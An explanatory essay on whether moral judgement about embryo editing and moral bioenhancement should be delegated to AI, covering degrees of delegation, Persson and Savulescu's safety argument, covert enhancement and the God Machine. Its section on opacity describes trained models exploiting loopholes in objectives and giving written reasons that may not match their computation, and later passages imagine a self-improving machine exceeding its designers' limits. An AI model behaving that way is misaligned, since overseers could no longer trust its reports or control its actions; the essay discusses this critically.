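# Should moral judgement about technologies that change human beings be delegated to AI systems we cannot fully assess?

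## What does it mean to hand over moral judgement about changing people?

Human-shaping technologies alter the capacities, motives or development of people, including those not yet born. Whether to use one is partly a medical question, but it is also a moral one, because somebody has to decide which changes to a person are worth making and who may make them on whose behalf. Over roughly the past decade, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed that artificial intelligence (AI) could help people with moral questions in general, and some have considered letting it answer them outright. The dispute is about delegation, which means letting another agent settle a question or make a decision in one's place, wholly or in part.

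### Technologies that change people

Parents can already buy embryo selection. A fertility clinic tests several embryos and the parents choose which to implant. Selection changes which child is born without altering any embryo's genes. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* describes a company, Nucleus Genomics, which says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also predict height, body mass index, eye colour and intelligence. Intelligence, like many common diseases, is polygenic: many genes each contribute a little, which makes prediction hard. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) opposes using such tests to choose nonmedical traits, a position its ethics committee takes in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026). A report from the society's committees calls the technique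 "nascent and unproven" even for estimating disease risk, and ASRM advises clinics not to use it for now.

Embryo editing changes a child's DNA, and the change passes to the child's descendants. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports on two research teams that used base editing, which changes one letter of DNA at a time, on donated human embryos. Both teams found fewer large chromosomal errors than older methods produce. But in some embryos only some cells were edited (mosaicism), and both teams found changes to genes they had not targeted. The law in 70 countries treats making babies this way as too dangerous. It is illegal in the United States, where at least two start-ups are nonetheless working towards it, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making* (2026).

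Devices can change people after birth. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) discusses brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain to a computer through either implanted electrodes or sensors worn on the head. Some Chinese schools have tried headbands meant to measure pupils' attention, and military planners are interested in interfaces that would dampen fear. Erler and Müller distinguish enhancements from tools such as a calculator, which gets its user to the right answer without improving the user's arithmetic.

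Some of these interventions are meant to change character. Moral bioenhancement is the use of drugs or genetic or neural interventions to make people's motives or conduct morally better. Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, also includes hormonal treatments. The ambition is older than today's techniques. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* recounts that José Delgado, a pioneer of brain stimulation, thought a "psycho-civilized society" would need biomedical as well as educational measures to reduce tendencies towards violence.

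### A licensing case

Suppose a country allows embryo editing under licence. A company applies to the national licensing board for permission to offer an edit that it says will make the resulting children much less prone to violent aggression as adults. The board can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. An AI system, a large language model like those behind today's chatbots, can advise the board or decide in its place. This invented case assumes more science than exists. Laurie Zoloth, a professor of religion and ethics whom Hunt interviewed, notes that knowledge of how genes affect behaviour is still very limited.

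Dealing with the application involves four jobs. Factual prediction means estimating how far the edit would reduce violence, how many embryos would come out mosaic and what else the edit might do. Moral deliberation means weighing reasons to work out what ought to be done, for example whether fewer assaults justify altering a child who cannot consent, or whether parents are entitled to make this choice. The decision is the vote on the licence. Enforcement means making sure the decision is followed, for example by inspecting clinics and closing those that edit without permission.

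Engineers have long divided up automated work in a similar way. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) cites a scheme with four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Moral deliberation falls somewhere between analysis and choice, with no stage of its own, so a board that handed "the analysis" to a machine could also hand over the weighing of reasons without noticing.

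Good enough predictions would not make the weighing unnecessary, because two board members could accept every number in the application and still vote on opposite sides. In support of the edit, the philosopher Thomas Douglas suggests, in a passage quoted in *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement*, that aggression can cloud a person's mind, making reasoning difficult and sympathy unlikely. But Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, also concedes that people agree little on which motives are morally good, and even less on what makes a motive good. Some judge a motive by its consequences and others by its place in a virtuous character. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, records a further dispute over whether better behaviour is enough if a person's moral reasoning, insight and will stay as they were. One board member might therefore see a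 child with better motives, while the other sees a capacity reduction, the deliberate lowering of a human ability, which some philosophers defend as a loss worth accepting for safety.

### Degrees of delegation

The board can give the system more or less of this work. At the lowest degree, the system only supplies facts. It gathers the studies, estimates the effect on violent crime and flags the medical risks, while the board decides which facts matter, weighs them and votes. Even then, some moral judgement passes to the system. Before anyone can predict the rate of "violent aggression", someone must decide whether the term covers a woman hitting back at an attacker. The system must also present its findings in some order and format, and O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) point out in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* that both affect how people reason.

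A system may instead question the board's reasoning without proposing an answer. The designs that O'Neill and colleagues survey include a Socratic assistant, which would use dialogue to test whether a user's beliefs are factually and logically sound. If a board member would license the edit but would never put a calming drug in school meals, such a system could ask what the difference is. The board keeps control of its reasons and its conclusion but gives up some control over which doubts are raised.

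When the system makes a recommendation, it names an outcome, such as refusing a licence, or granting one for ten years and following up every child. The board can still reject the advice. Deference becomes possible at this degree of delegation. To defer is to adopt another's judgement because they hold it, without relying on one's own grasp of the reasons. The minutes of the meeting would not show whether a member deferred, by voting for the recommendation because the system is usually right, or voted for it after reading the argument and finding it sound.

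A veto lets the system block a licence but not grant one. The board could still refuse an application by itself, but it would need the system's agreement to approve one. Safety engineers often use this arrangement, which they call an interlock. Shneiderman mentions ignition locks that keep a drunk driver from starting the car, and aircraft controls that will not reverse the engines' thrust until a gauge shows the plane is on the ground. Those devices check for a physical condition that nobody disputes, whereas a veto over embryo licences would depend on a disputed moral one. A veto is often the cautious choice, but if the edit really would prevent killings, mistakenly blocking it would also lead to deaths.

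When the system decides, its decision is the board's. Berber calls this "exhaustive" because people give up the role of moral decision-maker and only carry out the system's decisions. With "auxiliary" systems, people still take an active part in the decision. The board, or the parliament behind it, has no say on the application itself, but it still controls the terms on which it handed over the power, including whether it can take the power back.

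At the last degree of delegation, the system would also enforce its decisions. It would withhold gene-editing materials from unlicensed laboratories, check genetic records and suspend clinics on its own authority. Human officials can refuse to carry out a decision they find monstrous, and a country that automates enforcement loses that safeguard. People could then interrupt the system only by means they had built in beforehand.

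These degrees rank systems by how much they may decide, not by how much work they do. Shneiderman criticises the common habit of treating automation and human control as a trade-off, in which more of one means less of the other. A system that only supplies facts could run millions of simulations for a board that keeps every decision, while a very simple program with a veto could overrule the board every week.

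### What may resist inspection

How much moral judgement a board should hand over depends partly on what it can find out about the system. A system is opaque when its users cannot adequately inspect its values, reasoning or effects. These three need separate treatment because a remedy for one may not help with the others.

A language model's values are hard to inspect because of how developers make it. The model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The parameters start random. A training program runs the model on passages of text, compares its predictions with what actually came next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of words, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. In a second phase, human raters,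 other models or automatic checks score the model's answers, and the program adjusts the same parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

No one ever enters a value such as "give the child's freedom this much weight against public safety". Developers may write down principles for the scoring to follow, but the parameters that training produces can differ from what the developers wanted. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes two familiar ways this happens. Designers give a system an incomplete objective, or the system exploits loopholes in the objective to score well while defeating its purpose. If raters favoured answers about embryo editing that sounded careful, training would reward sounding careful, whether or not the resulting model gave the children's interests proper weight. The board cannot look up a system's alignment, which is the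 degree to which its aims match those of the people it acts for. Companies and standards bodies also shape such systems, and O'Neill and colleagues argue that no user could fully reconstruct the influence of all these outsiders' values.

Opacity of reasoning means that the board cannot follow how the system got from the application to its recommendation. O'Neill and colleagues, writing in 2022, expect the computation inside any capable ethics assistant to be too complex for a person to follow. They also note that the factors behind a machine-learning system's output do not translate easily into human concepts, let alone moral ones. A current language model will readily write out reasons for its advice, which the board can assess as it would anyone's. These reasons are very useful, but they may not describe the computation that produced the advice, so a good written argument is weak evidence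 about how the system will treat the next application.

Even if the board could see the system's values and reasoning, it would not know the long-run effects of following the system. A board using a printed checklist, with every rule and weight on the page, still would not know how the edited children would fare at forty, or what it would be like to live in a generation with less aggression. Hunt quotes Zoloth's observation that nobody can run a trial of such a pregnancy without an actual pregnancy and a child. A board of human experts would not know these effects either. The usual remedy for a system one cannot see into is to try it and watch the results, but here the results would come slowly and the children would bear any harm.

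Tomašev and colleagues list features of a task that affect how safely it can be delegated, and the licence looks bad on several of them. Its results are hard to verify, and they say such tasks need either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. It is also hard to reverse, because later generations inherit the edit. And people disagree about what would count as success, in which case Tomašev and colleagues want humans to specify the values. They have in mind matters of preference, such as what makes a logo compelling. Many philosophers would deny that moral questions are matters of preference, but the practical difficulty is much the same, because no test that all sides accept will show that the system chose rightly.

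### Judging well and being allowed to judge

Tomašev and colleagues remark that fully autonomous agents would have to be trusted with moral decisions, and that people may never permit this, since present agents severely lack the capacity to make such decisions. The remark combines a question of competence, whether a machine judges well, with a question of authority, whether people may let it judge. The question of authority would remain even if the machine's judgement improved.

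The design of AI agents already reflects something of this difference, because people can choose how much autonomy an agent has separately from how capable it is. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five roles for an agent's user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They show how developers could set up the same imaginary agent for any of these roles without changing its model, its tools or the user's request. Developers could therefore make a highly capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run unsupervised.

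The licensing board has its authority because a legislature set it up, gave it a task and can call it to account. An outsider who would decide every application better does not get a vote on that basis. Accountability is particularly difficult with a machine because, as O'Neill and colleagues observe, it may not be something that anyone can punish or hold responsible for its advice. A parliament could also follow every proper procedure and still hand licensing decisions to a system that judges badly. Evidence that the system predicts violence better than the board's own experts, or argues better than its ethicists, would help show that it is competent, but not that the citizens whose children are at stake had agreed to let a machine decide.

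## Why do some philosophers say human capacities must be reduced for safety?

The company applying to the licensing board could defend its edit as a benefit to the children who receive it. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu also want people to be less inclined to do harm, but their reason is that everyone else's survival may depend on it. They made the argument in a 2008 article, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, and expanded it in a 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*. They mainly want to change people's motivation, though critics have often taken them to be asking for limits on human intelligence.

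### The argument

Persson and Savulescu start from the claim that it is easier to do great harm than equal good. Their example in 2008 was Seung-Hui Cho, who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in a couple of minutes. They wrote that people almost never get the chance to save 32 lives as quickly. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, calls this "manifestly absurd". In December 2009 an airline passenger, Jasper Schuringa, probably saved all 290 people on board when he jumped on a man who was trying to blow up the plane as it came in to land at Detroit. Vaccines save millions of lives, and giving 32 children a polio vaccine on a sugar lump takes about as long as Cho's shooting did.

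Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that a rescuer has to wait for an emergency. Anyone with a car in a crowded city could kill several people today, whereas Schuringa could save his fellow passengers only because there was a bomber on his flight. Harming also takes less knowledge. English settlers spread smallpox with infected blankets, while protecting people from it took medical research and eventually a ten-year campaign that had to cover every country.

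Their second argument for the same premise is weaker. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed. A killer, they argue, therefore takes away a person's whole future, while a rescuer supplies only one of the countless conditions for that future and deserves only part of the credit. But in the same article they define a benefit as making someone better off than that person would have been without the act. By that definition, a man pulled from a river gains every good year he goes on to live, the same years he would have lost if someone had drowned him.

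The premise is more convincing when the harm is permanent. Persson and Savulescu define Ultimate Harm as an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. A single act could cause it but couldn't permanently rule it out. Harris objects that killing a madman who is about to set off a doomsday machine saves the world as quickly as he would have destroyed it. Persson and Savulescu reply that this keeps the world safe only until another madman tries.

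Their next premise is that scientific knowledge spreads destructive power. In the middle of the last century, a few states gained the means to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect perhaps millions of people to gain such means this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. In a 2008 passage that Harris quotes, they note that scientists had already built a polio virus artificially and altered mousepox so that it killed every mouse. Cognitive enhancement means improving memory, attention or reasoning with drugs, implants or genetic changes. It would speed up science and so give more people these powers sooner.

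They argue that human motives have not kept up with technology. People evolved in small groups whose simple tools affected only their surroundings and the near future, and they still care most about themselves and those close to them. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* also lists nepotism, xenophobia and neglect of future people as inherited failings. Education is only a partial remedy, because people often know what is right but fail to do it. Persson and Savulescu think that moral progress since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates has been very small compared with technical progress.

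That last claim is hard to reconcile with their own evidence. They quote Steven Pinker's estimate that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had killed the same proportion of the population as the wars of a typical tribal society. By those figures, the death rate from war fell about twentyfold without any drug. They answer that weapons have also improved, so one outbreak of violence might now end everything.

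Finally, a population of billions is bound to include a few people who want mass destruction, unless moral improvement reaches nearly everyone. Persson and Savulescu therefore conclude that until effective moral enhancement exists, scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse", and more so if cognitive enhancement speeds it up.

The argument does not assume that many people are wicked. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), Persson and Savulescu agree with the philosopher William MacAskill that people rarely do harm for its own sake. But they think catastrophe is still a serious danger, because people seeking ordinary advantages for themselves and their families can cause it as a side effect or by mistake.

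### What they would and would not limit

Harris reads Persson and Savulescu as wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold until moral enhancement is perfect. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, finds it hard to read their 2008 article any other way. She has some grounds for this, because in it Persson and Savulescu compare further scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, which they say it would be "almost crazy" to enter. Fenton replies that the gain looks small only to people who already live well, and could be very large for people struggling with disease, disability or failed crops.

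In 2011 they rejected the reading outright. They argued that biological moral enhancement will take a great deal of science to develop, so it would be incoherent for them to hold science back, and they saw no reason not to pursue both kinds of enhancement at once. But they hardened one claim, suggesting that technological development has been for the worse, all things considered, since about the time that weapons capable of Ultimate Harm appeared, and that this holds for as long as people cannot handle those weapons responsibly. By 2024 they thought that people might also need cognitive enhancement to predict the consequences of their actions.

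So they do not propose lowering anybody's intelligence or forbidding people to raise it. The debate has often confused four proposals that would take different things from a person. Imagine a virologist who could make a lethal new strain of smallpox. A government could lower her ability, perhaps with a drug that damaged her memory for technical detail. It could withhold enhancement by denying her a drug that would make her more skilled. It could change her motives, so that she kept all her skill but lost any wish to kill with it. Or it could block the act by fitting her laboratory's DNA-making machine with software that rejects dangerous sequences. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes an imaginary computer, the God Machine, that would also block acts, by predicting people's decisions and preventing atrocious ones.

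Persson and Savulescu mainly propose changing people's motives. Harris mentions lowering people's intelligence only to show where he thinks such extreme caution leads. But Persson and Savulescu caused some of the confusion themselves. They ended the 2008 article with the Deplorable Word, a curse in C. S. Lewis's children's stories that kills everyone except the speaker, and suggested that the only answer might be to alter human beings so that they either could not say it or would never wish to. Only the first change removes an ability, since a person who never wishes to say the word might still say it under threat or by accident.

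Some treatments make a person less dangerous but also take away something valuable. Hormonal castration, which Persson and Savulescu cite as an effective intervention, reduces a paedophile's sex drive and so the risk that he will assault a child. It also deprives him of sexual enjoyment, and they would prefer a treatment that redirected his desires towards adults. The edit before the licensing board could have a similar drawback. Persson and Savulescu accept that moral life needs some anger, for instance to make offenders change their ways, and a child who is less prone to rage may also be slower to stand up to someone who deserves it.

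### When having less of a capacity is good for you

Losing some of a capacity can sometimes make a person better off. In *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?* (2014), Earp, Savulescu and colleagues contrast two definitions of enhancement. On the usual one, a treatment enhances people if it makes some function do more of what it normally does, as a stimulant can strengthen concentration. They prefer a definition they call welfarist, under which a treatment enhances people if it raises their chances of leading a good life in their circumstances. Weakening a capacity can then count as an enhancement. Soldiers might take propranolol, a beta-blocker, to make their memories of war less intense. A woman who cannot stop loving a violent husband might be better off with a drug that weakened her attachment. Even empathy can be excessive, since some grief counsellors feel their clients' pain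 so strongly that they cannot do their job.

Earp and colleagues expect the best candidates for reduction to be capacities that evolved under living conditions that have since changed. The fight-or-flight response helped people who lived among predators, but it may now contribute to anxiety and heart disease. Persson and Savulescu make the same kind of argument about outdated motives, but here the harm falls mainly on other people rather than on the person who has the motive, as when a terrorist acts on hatred of outsiders.

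The welfarist definition therefore does not settle cases in which one person gives something up and others become safer. Earp and colleagues say that a treatment can enhance the person who takes it and still be bad overall, because of the injustice it leads to. A treatment could also protect everyone else and leave its recipient worse off. A less aggressive child might stay out of prison, or might spend ten years being bullied. In the second case the board would have to justify the edit by appealing to the safety of strangers. It would need evidence that the danger to them is real and that the edit reduces it, as well as a reason why this child should be made worse off when better policing, for example, might do as much. Earp and colleagues, citing Levy, note that changing people's surroundings is often better than changing their biology.

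### How the risk adds up

The danger to strangers depends on how many people could cause a catastrophe and how likely each of them is to do it. Let N be the number of people who could, and p the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently of one another, the chance that none of them does is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The yearly risk is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

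Suppose that 100,000 people (N) could cause a catastrophe and that each has a one-in-a-million chance (p) of doing so in a given year. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either number. The risk of catastrophe is then about 9.5% a year, even though each person is almost certain to do nothing, and 63% over ten years. Halving N lowers the yearly risk to about 4.9%, and halving p has practically the same effect. That still leaves a 39% chance of catastrophe within a decade, which helps explain why Persson and Savulescu are not content with modest improvements.

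Because N and p are interchangeable here, the calculation gives no special support to changing people's motives. A government could halve the number of people with access to dangerous pathogens without altering anyone's brain, and this would reduce the risk as much as halving everyone's inclination to misuse them.

The formula also has no term for defence, which Harris thinks matters most. More intelligent scientists could produce vaccines faster against engineered diseases, and they might find ways to divert asteroids or limit climate change. Fenton similarly thinks that refusing cognitive enhancement might itself endanger humanity, because of climate change. Suppose that cognitive enhancement doubles the number of people who could cause a catastrophe, to 200,000. With nothing else changed, the yearly risk rises to about 18%. If better defences stop half of all attempts, the risk returns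 to 9.5%, and if they stop three quarters, it falls to 4.9%. The danger of cognitive enhancement therefore depends on whether defence improves faster than the ability to attack spreads. Persson and Savulescu's premise about the ease of harm is a reason to expect that it won't, at least for disease. The premise is much less relevant to asteroids, because people don't cause asteroid impacts.

Catastrophes can also begin without malice. Harris borrows the astronomer Martin Rees's idea of the global "village idiot", an incompetent person with access to powerful technology, and mentions the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If half of p came from errors, a perfect moral drug taken by everybody would still leave a yearly risk of 4.9%. Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence and negligence may be just as dangerous as malice. They claim that moral enhancement is necessary to remove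 the danger, but not that it would be sufficient.

A larger problem is that dangerous people are probably not spread evenly through the population. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and that the others have none. The total risk is again about 9.5%. Now suppose everyone is offered a drug that works perfectly, and 90% take it. If the dangerous people are as willing as anyone else to take it, the risk falls to about 1%. If they all refuse, it stays at 9.5%, because the 90,000 people who took the drug were never going to cause a catastrophe.

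The treatment could also make some people worse. Torres (2017), in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, argues that moral bioenhancement could reduce the threat from some kinds of malicious agent but increase it from others. A man who believes that God wants him to cleanse the world does not lack moral motivation, and giving him more of it might remove his last hesitation. If the drug halved the danger from 80 of the 100 dangerous people but tripled it from the other 20, the yearly risk would still be about 9.5%. Agar goes further in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, arguing that biomedical attempts to improve moral motivation substantially will almost inevitably make people morally worse.

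Climate change does not fit the formula, because no single person can cause it. Agar says it is the route to Ultimate Harm that Persson and Savulescu emphasise most in discussing moral bioenhancement in *Unfit for the Future*. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* attributes threats of this kind to widespread reluctance to change behaviour. A treatment that made most voters care somewhat more about their grandchildren could therefore help a good deal, even if a stubborn minority refused it. The case for compelling everyone to be treated rests on the threat from terrorists, so it cannot simply be carried over to climate change.

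### Which kind of enhancement comes first?

Harris also objects to delaying cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is available. People die every day of conditions that faster science might have prevented, and nobody knows how long moral enhancement will take to develop, if it can be developed at all. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that the delay would hold back moral enhancement too, because developing it will take the kind of scientific advance that cognitive enhancement could bring forward. They call this a "spinning wheel of delays". Persson and Savulescu say they want both kinds of enhancement at once. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves open who should get the cognitive drugs while the moral ones do not exist.

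Gordon and Ragonese propose rationing cognitive enhancement in two stages. At first, regulators would allow advanced cognitive enhancement only for researchers trying to develop safe moral enhancement. Once those researchers succeeded, anyone could have cognitive enhancement if they accepted moral enhancement first. The scheme would limit how many more people become dangerous, but it would do nothing about people who are dangerous already. Persson and Savulescu think this existing danger is serious enough to make moral enhancement urgent.

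The scheme also relies on distinguishing cognitive from moral enhancement. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), doubt that anyone can pursue one without the other, because they regard certain moral goods as essential to thinking well. Harris also believes that moral enhancement must be largely cognitive. Racial prejudice, for example, usually involves false beliefs, which education can correct. Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps against racism, but they suspect that people who express respectable opinions often remain hostile to outsiders and act on that hostility when resources run short, and they mention Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia.

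### Compulsory and secret treatment

If the most dangerous people are also the least likely to volunteer, a voluntary moral enhancement programme may miss the people it is meant for. Persson and Savulescu therefore concluded in 2008 that "safe, effective moral enhancement would be compulsory". Torres argues that moral bioenhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public.

Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, report that Persson and Savulescu had stopped advocating compulsory moral enhancement in their recent writings, though without opposing it. Rakić and Ćirković do oppose it. They argue that freedom is part of what makes human life worth preserving, so a state that imposed moral enhancement would already be doing some of the damage it was meant to prevent. They also fear that a future totalitarian state, with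 better surveillance and genetic screening than any past one, could last indefinitely. They propose voluntary treatments that would make people think further ahead and respect other people's liberty more. This is a plausible response to climate change but a much less plausible one to the hidden "basement labs" they describe, because one person who declines the treatment is enough to run such a lab.

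Parker Crutchfield, a philosopher at Western Michigan University's medical school, argues in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019) that if moral bioenhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought also to be secret. He treats it as a public health measure, like vaccination or quarantine. Children would receive it at their vaccination appointments, without their parents' knowledge or any mention in their medical records. Nobody could then refuse it or suffer the distress of being treated against their will. Crutchfield concedes that a covert programme would do worse than an open one on transparency and social trust, but he thinks it would do better on utility, liberty, equality and fairness. The article's argument is conditional, and he allows that readers who cannot accept secrecy may prefer to give up compulsion. His *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021) drops the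 condition and recommends a programme that is both compulsory and covert.

In the case for compulsion that Crutchfield reviews, Ultimate Harm is indefinitely bad, so any measure necessary to prevent it would be justified. That reasoning supports too much. If Harris is right that human survival depends on better science, it would equally justify forcing cognitive enhancement on everybody, which Persson and Savulescu consider dangerous without moral enhancement.

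Austin-Eames (2023) asks in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?* how much safety secrecy would add. He imagines a government that disguised Covid-19 vaccines as flu jabs. Only about 3% of people in the United Kingdom refused the Covid vaccine in the summer of 2021, so the deception would have added little protection and risked a catastrophic loss of trust if it came out. The comparison is weaker for a moral drug, because the people who refuse it may be far more dangerous than average. If all 100 of the dangerous people in the earlier example were among the 3%, an open programme would do nothing to stop them.

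Other objections to secrecy are stronger. Austin-Eames points out that people can dissent from a programme only if they know about it. Alexander Zambrano, whose criticisms Crutchfield answers in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019), argues that secrecy undermines autonomy more than open compulsion does. Secrecy would prevent citizens from voting out the government that medicates them or holding anyone else to account. It would also give the few officials who know about the treatment enormous power over what everyone else wants. Crutchfield assumes that the treatment is safe, but secrecy is also bad medical practice, because a doctor who saw a strange reaction in a child would find nothing in the records to explain it.

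### Whether any treatment works

Persson and Savulescu have never claimed to have a suitable treatment. In 2008 they judged biomedical moral enhancement to be possible "only to a very small extent", and in 2011 they admitted that the techniques were not imminent and might come too late. Crutchfield wrote in 2019 that the technology was between non-existent and nascent, and that clearly no current form was safe and effective enough for his purpose. Gordon and Ragonese are a little more hopeful about drugs. They think recent research suggests a growing capacity to improve moral decisions and behaviour, but they too treat safe and effective moral enhancement as yet to be developed.

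The most direct experimental evidence in this debate comes from brain stimulation. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a 2017 review, concludes that stimulation is likely to improve only particular capacities that contribute to moral behaviour. It also concludes that stimulation affects some behaviours and not others, sometimes for the worse. Greater empathy, for example, may make people kinder to members of their own group but harsher in retaliating against outsiders. That would be a very bad result for Persson and Savulescu, because hostility to outsiders is one of the things they most want to reduce.

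The genetic evidence is more indirect. Persson and Savulescu cite strong correlations between identical twins in their sense of justice and in altruism. They also cite Simon Baron-Cohen's argument that women generally have more empathy than men, and infer that biomedical methods could make men more moral by making them more like women in this respect. At best, this evidence shows that biology influences moral dispositions. It does not identify a gene that the licensing board's applicant could edit, or what else such an edit would change. Hormonal castration does reduce one kind of offence, but it does so by suppressing a single drive, without changing the offender's sense of justice.

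Directly testing whether a treatment prevents catastrophes would be nearly impossible. If an untreated person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, researchers would have to follow ten million untreated people for a year to expect ten catastrophes, and another ten million treated people to see whether the number fell to five. Trials would instead have to measure something more common, such as aggression or generosity, in ordinary volunteers. Regulators would then have to assume that a drug that makes students share more money in a laboratory game would also restrain the rare person who wants to release a plague.

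## Would a machine that prevents wrongdoing leave people free?

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagine a computer that would stop a would-be mass murderer just before the act, which a moral drug might fail to do. They doubt anyone will ever build one, but use it to ask what would be wrong with making terrible crimes impossible. The machine is also an extreme case of delegation, because it both judges people's choices and enforces its judgement.

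### How the machine works

The story takes place in 2050. Scientists have altered the genes of human embryos so that every neuron sends out a signal when it fires and responds to light from outside the body. A worldwide network passes the signals to the God Machine, a computer that teaches and improves itself. The machine uses the signals to read everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions.

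The machine usually only monitors people. But once a man has formed an intention to murder and will inevitably act on it, the machine changes his brain within nanoseconds and he drops the plan. He doesn't notice the interference, feels revulsion at killing an innocent person, and credits his moral education. The machine does not prevent small lies and infidelities. It seldom has to act, because biomedical treatment and other measures have already made nearly everyone more altruistic and fair. People know that the machine exists, but not how often it intervenes. Some who value complete freedom take extra moral training and therapy, hoping to lose every wicked intention so that the machine has nothing to change.

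People in the story disagree about whether acts such as adultery or cheating in exams are bad enough to prevent. In Vagena's *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού* (2018), a Greek translation of the article, the machine settles this by stopping only acts that would put someone in prison, and the prisons then close.

Savulescu and Persson do not count this as moral enhancement, since the machine blocks an act without improving the person's motives. They think an adult could autonomously choose to be connected, as Ulysses chose to be tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive. Children would be connected from the start and could disconnect when they grew up. Criminals would probably not volunteer, so the state would have to connect some people by force. Savulescu and Persson concede that those people would lose some autonomy, but think having no more victims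 of serious crime would outweigh the loss.

### The freedom to fall

Harris takes his objection from *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Milton's God could have prevented the fall but chose not to. Harris concludes that the ability to do right is worthless without the freedom to do wrong. Douglas (2013), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, compares this to a well-known defence of belief in God, according to which God allows evil because the value of being free to do it outweighs the harm. But Douglas denies that every moral treatment restricts the freedom to be immoral. He contrasts a treatment that implants a powerful desire to give to charity with one that reduces the emotional biases that distort a person's reasoning.

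In their 2016 reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu borrow an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A woman thinks about poisoning her husband and decides against it. Unknown to her, a mechanism in her brain would have forced this decision on her if she had been about to choose the poison. The mechanism never switched on, and she had the same reasons as anyone else who decides not to kill, so she seems to deserve as much credit. If so, a person can deserve credit for a decision even when no other decision was possible.

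Harris compares her to someone in a locked room who is not free to leave, even though they don't know it is locked. Persson and Savulescu answer that a person who wants to stay and never tries the door stays freely. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) replies that John Locke, who discussed the same case, held that the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to go. Harris also thinks that a government that secretly cancels a man's passport harms him even if he never tries to travel. He thinks the God Machine would likewise harm seriously ill people who save up painkillers in case they need to end their lives, if it secretly replaced the pills with sugar.

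Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different things. The man in the locked room makes up his own mind to stay, and if he stays to comfort a friend, he deserves credit. But he lacks freedom of action, since he could not leave if he tried. Harris's examples of the passport and the pills show that people can lose this freedom without noticing and that the loss can matter, but not that the woman deserves less credit for sparing her husband.

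The machine restricts freedom of will as well. In the 2012 version of the story, people could still form a wicked intention but could not carry it out. In the 2016 version, the machine can step in when someone is only about to decide. Persson and Savulescu admit that it removes the ability to choose murder, so the remaining disagreement is about how much that ability is worth. An ability can be valuable because of what it allows, as a passport is valuable because it allows travel. Persson and Savulescu see no value worth mentioning in the freedom to torture a child, compared with the child's suffering. Harris also complained that the machine would stop people learning from moral mistakes, and they reply that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion. In a passage that appears in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, David DeGrazia makes the related point that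 moral behaviour is very important however free it is.

That seems to me too quick a way with freedom in general, but it is a good answer about torture.

Harris makes a stronger argument when he asks what else such a machine would remove. A computer able to think for itself could go beyond its designers' list. It might reason that sight and sex lead people into temptation, and so make all future children blind and incapable of sexual pleasure, without those children knowing what they were missing.

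Frankfurt's mechanism is also secret, whereas people in the story know about the machine. Young (2020) argues in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* that they therefore seem unable to give anyone, including themselves, warranted praise for not committing a gross wrong. Suppose 1,000 people consider murder but don't commit it, 900 of them because the machine changed their minds. The other 100 deserve full credit, but nobody can tell who they are. If a woman put the poison away, neither she nor her husband would know whether they could trust her temper.

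### Little Alex

Michael Hauskeller's *Is it desirable to be able to do the undesirable?* (2017) discusses what he calls the Little Alex problem, after the narrator of Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Doctors inject Alex, a violent teenager, with a drug that makes him ill while he watches violent films, until even thinking about violence makes him sick. He stops attacking people, but only because he can't bear the nausea. Hauskeller uses the case to argue that moral enhancement would undermine moral freedom, which he regards as a great good.

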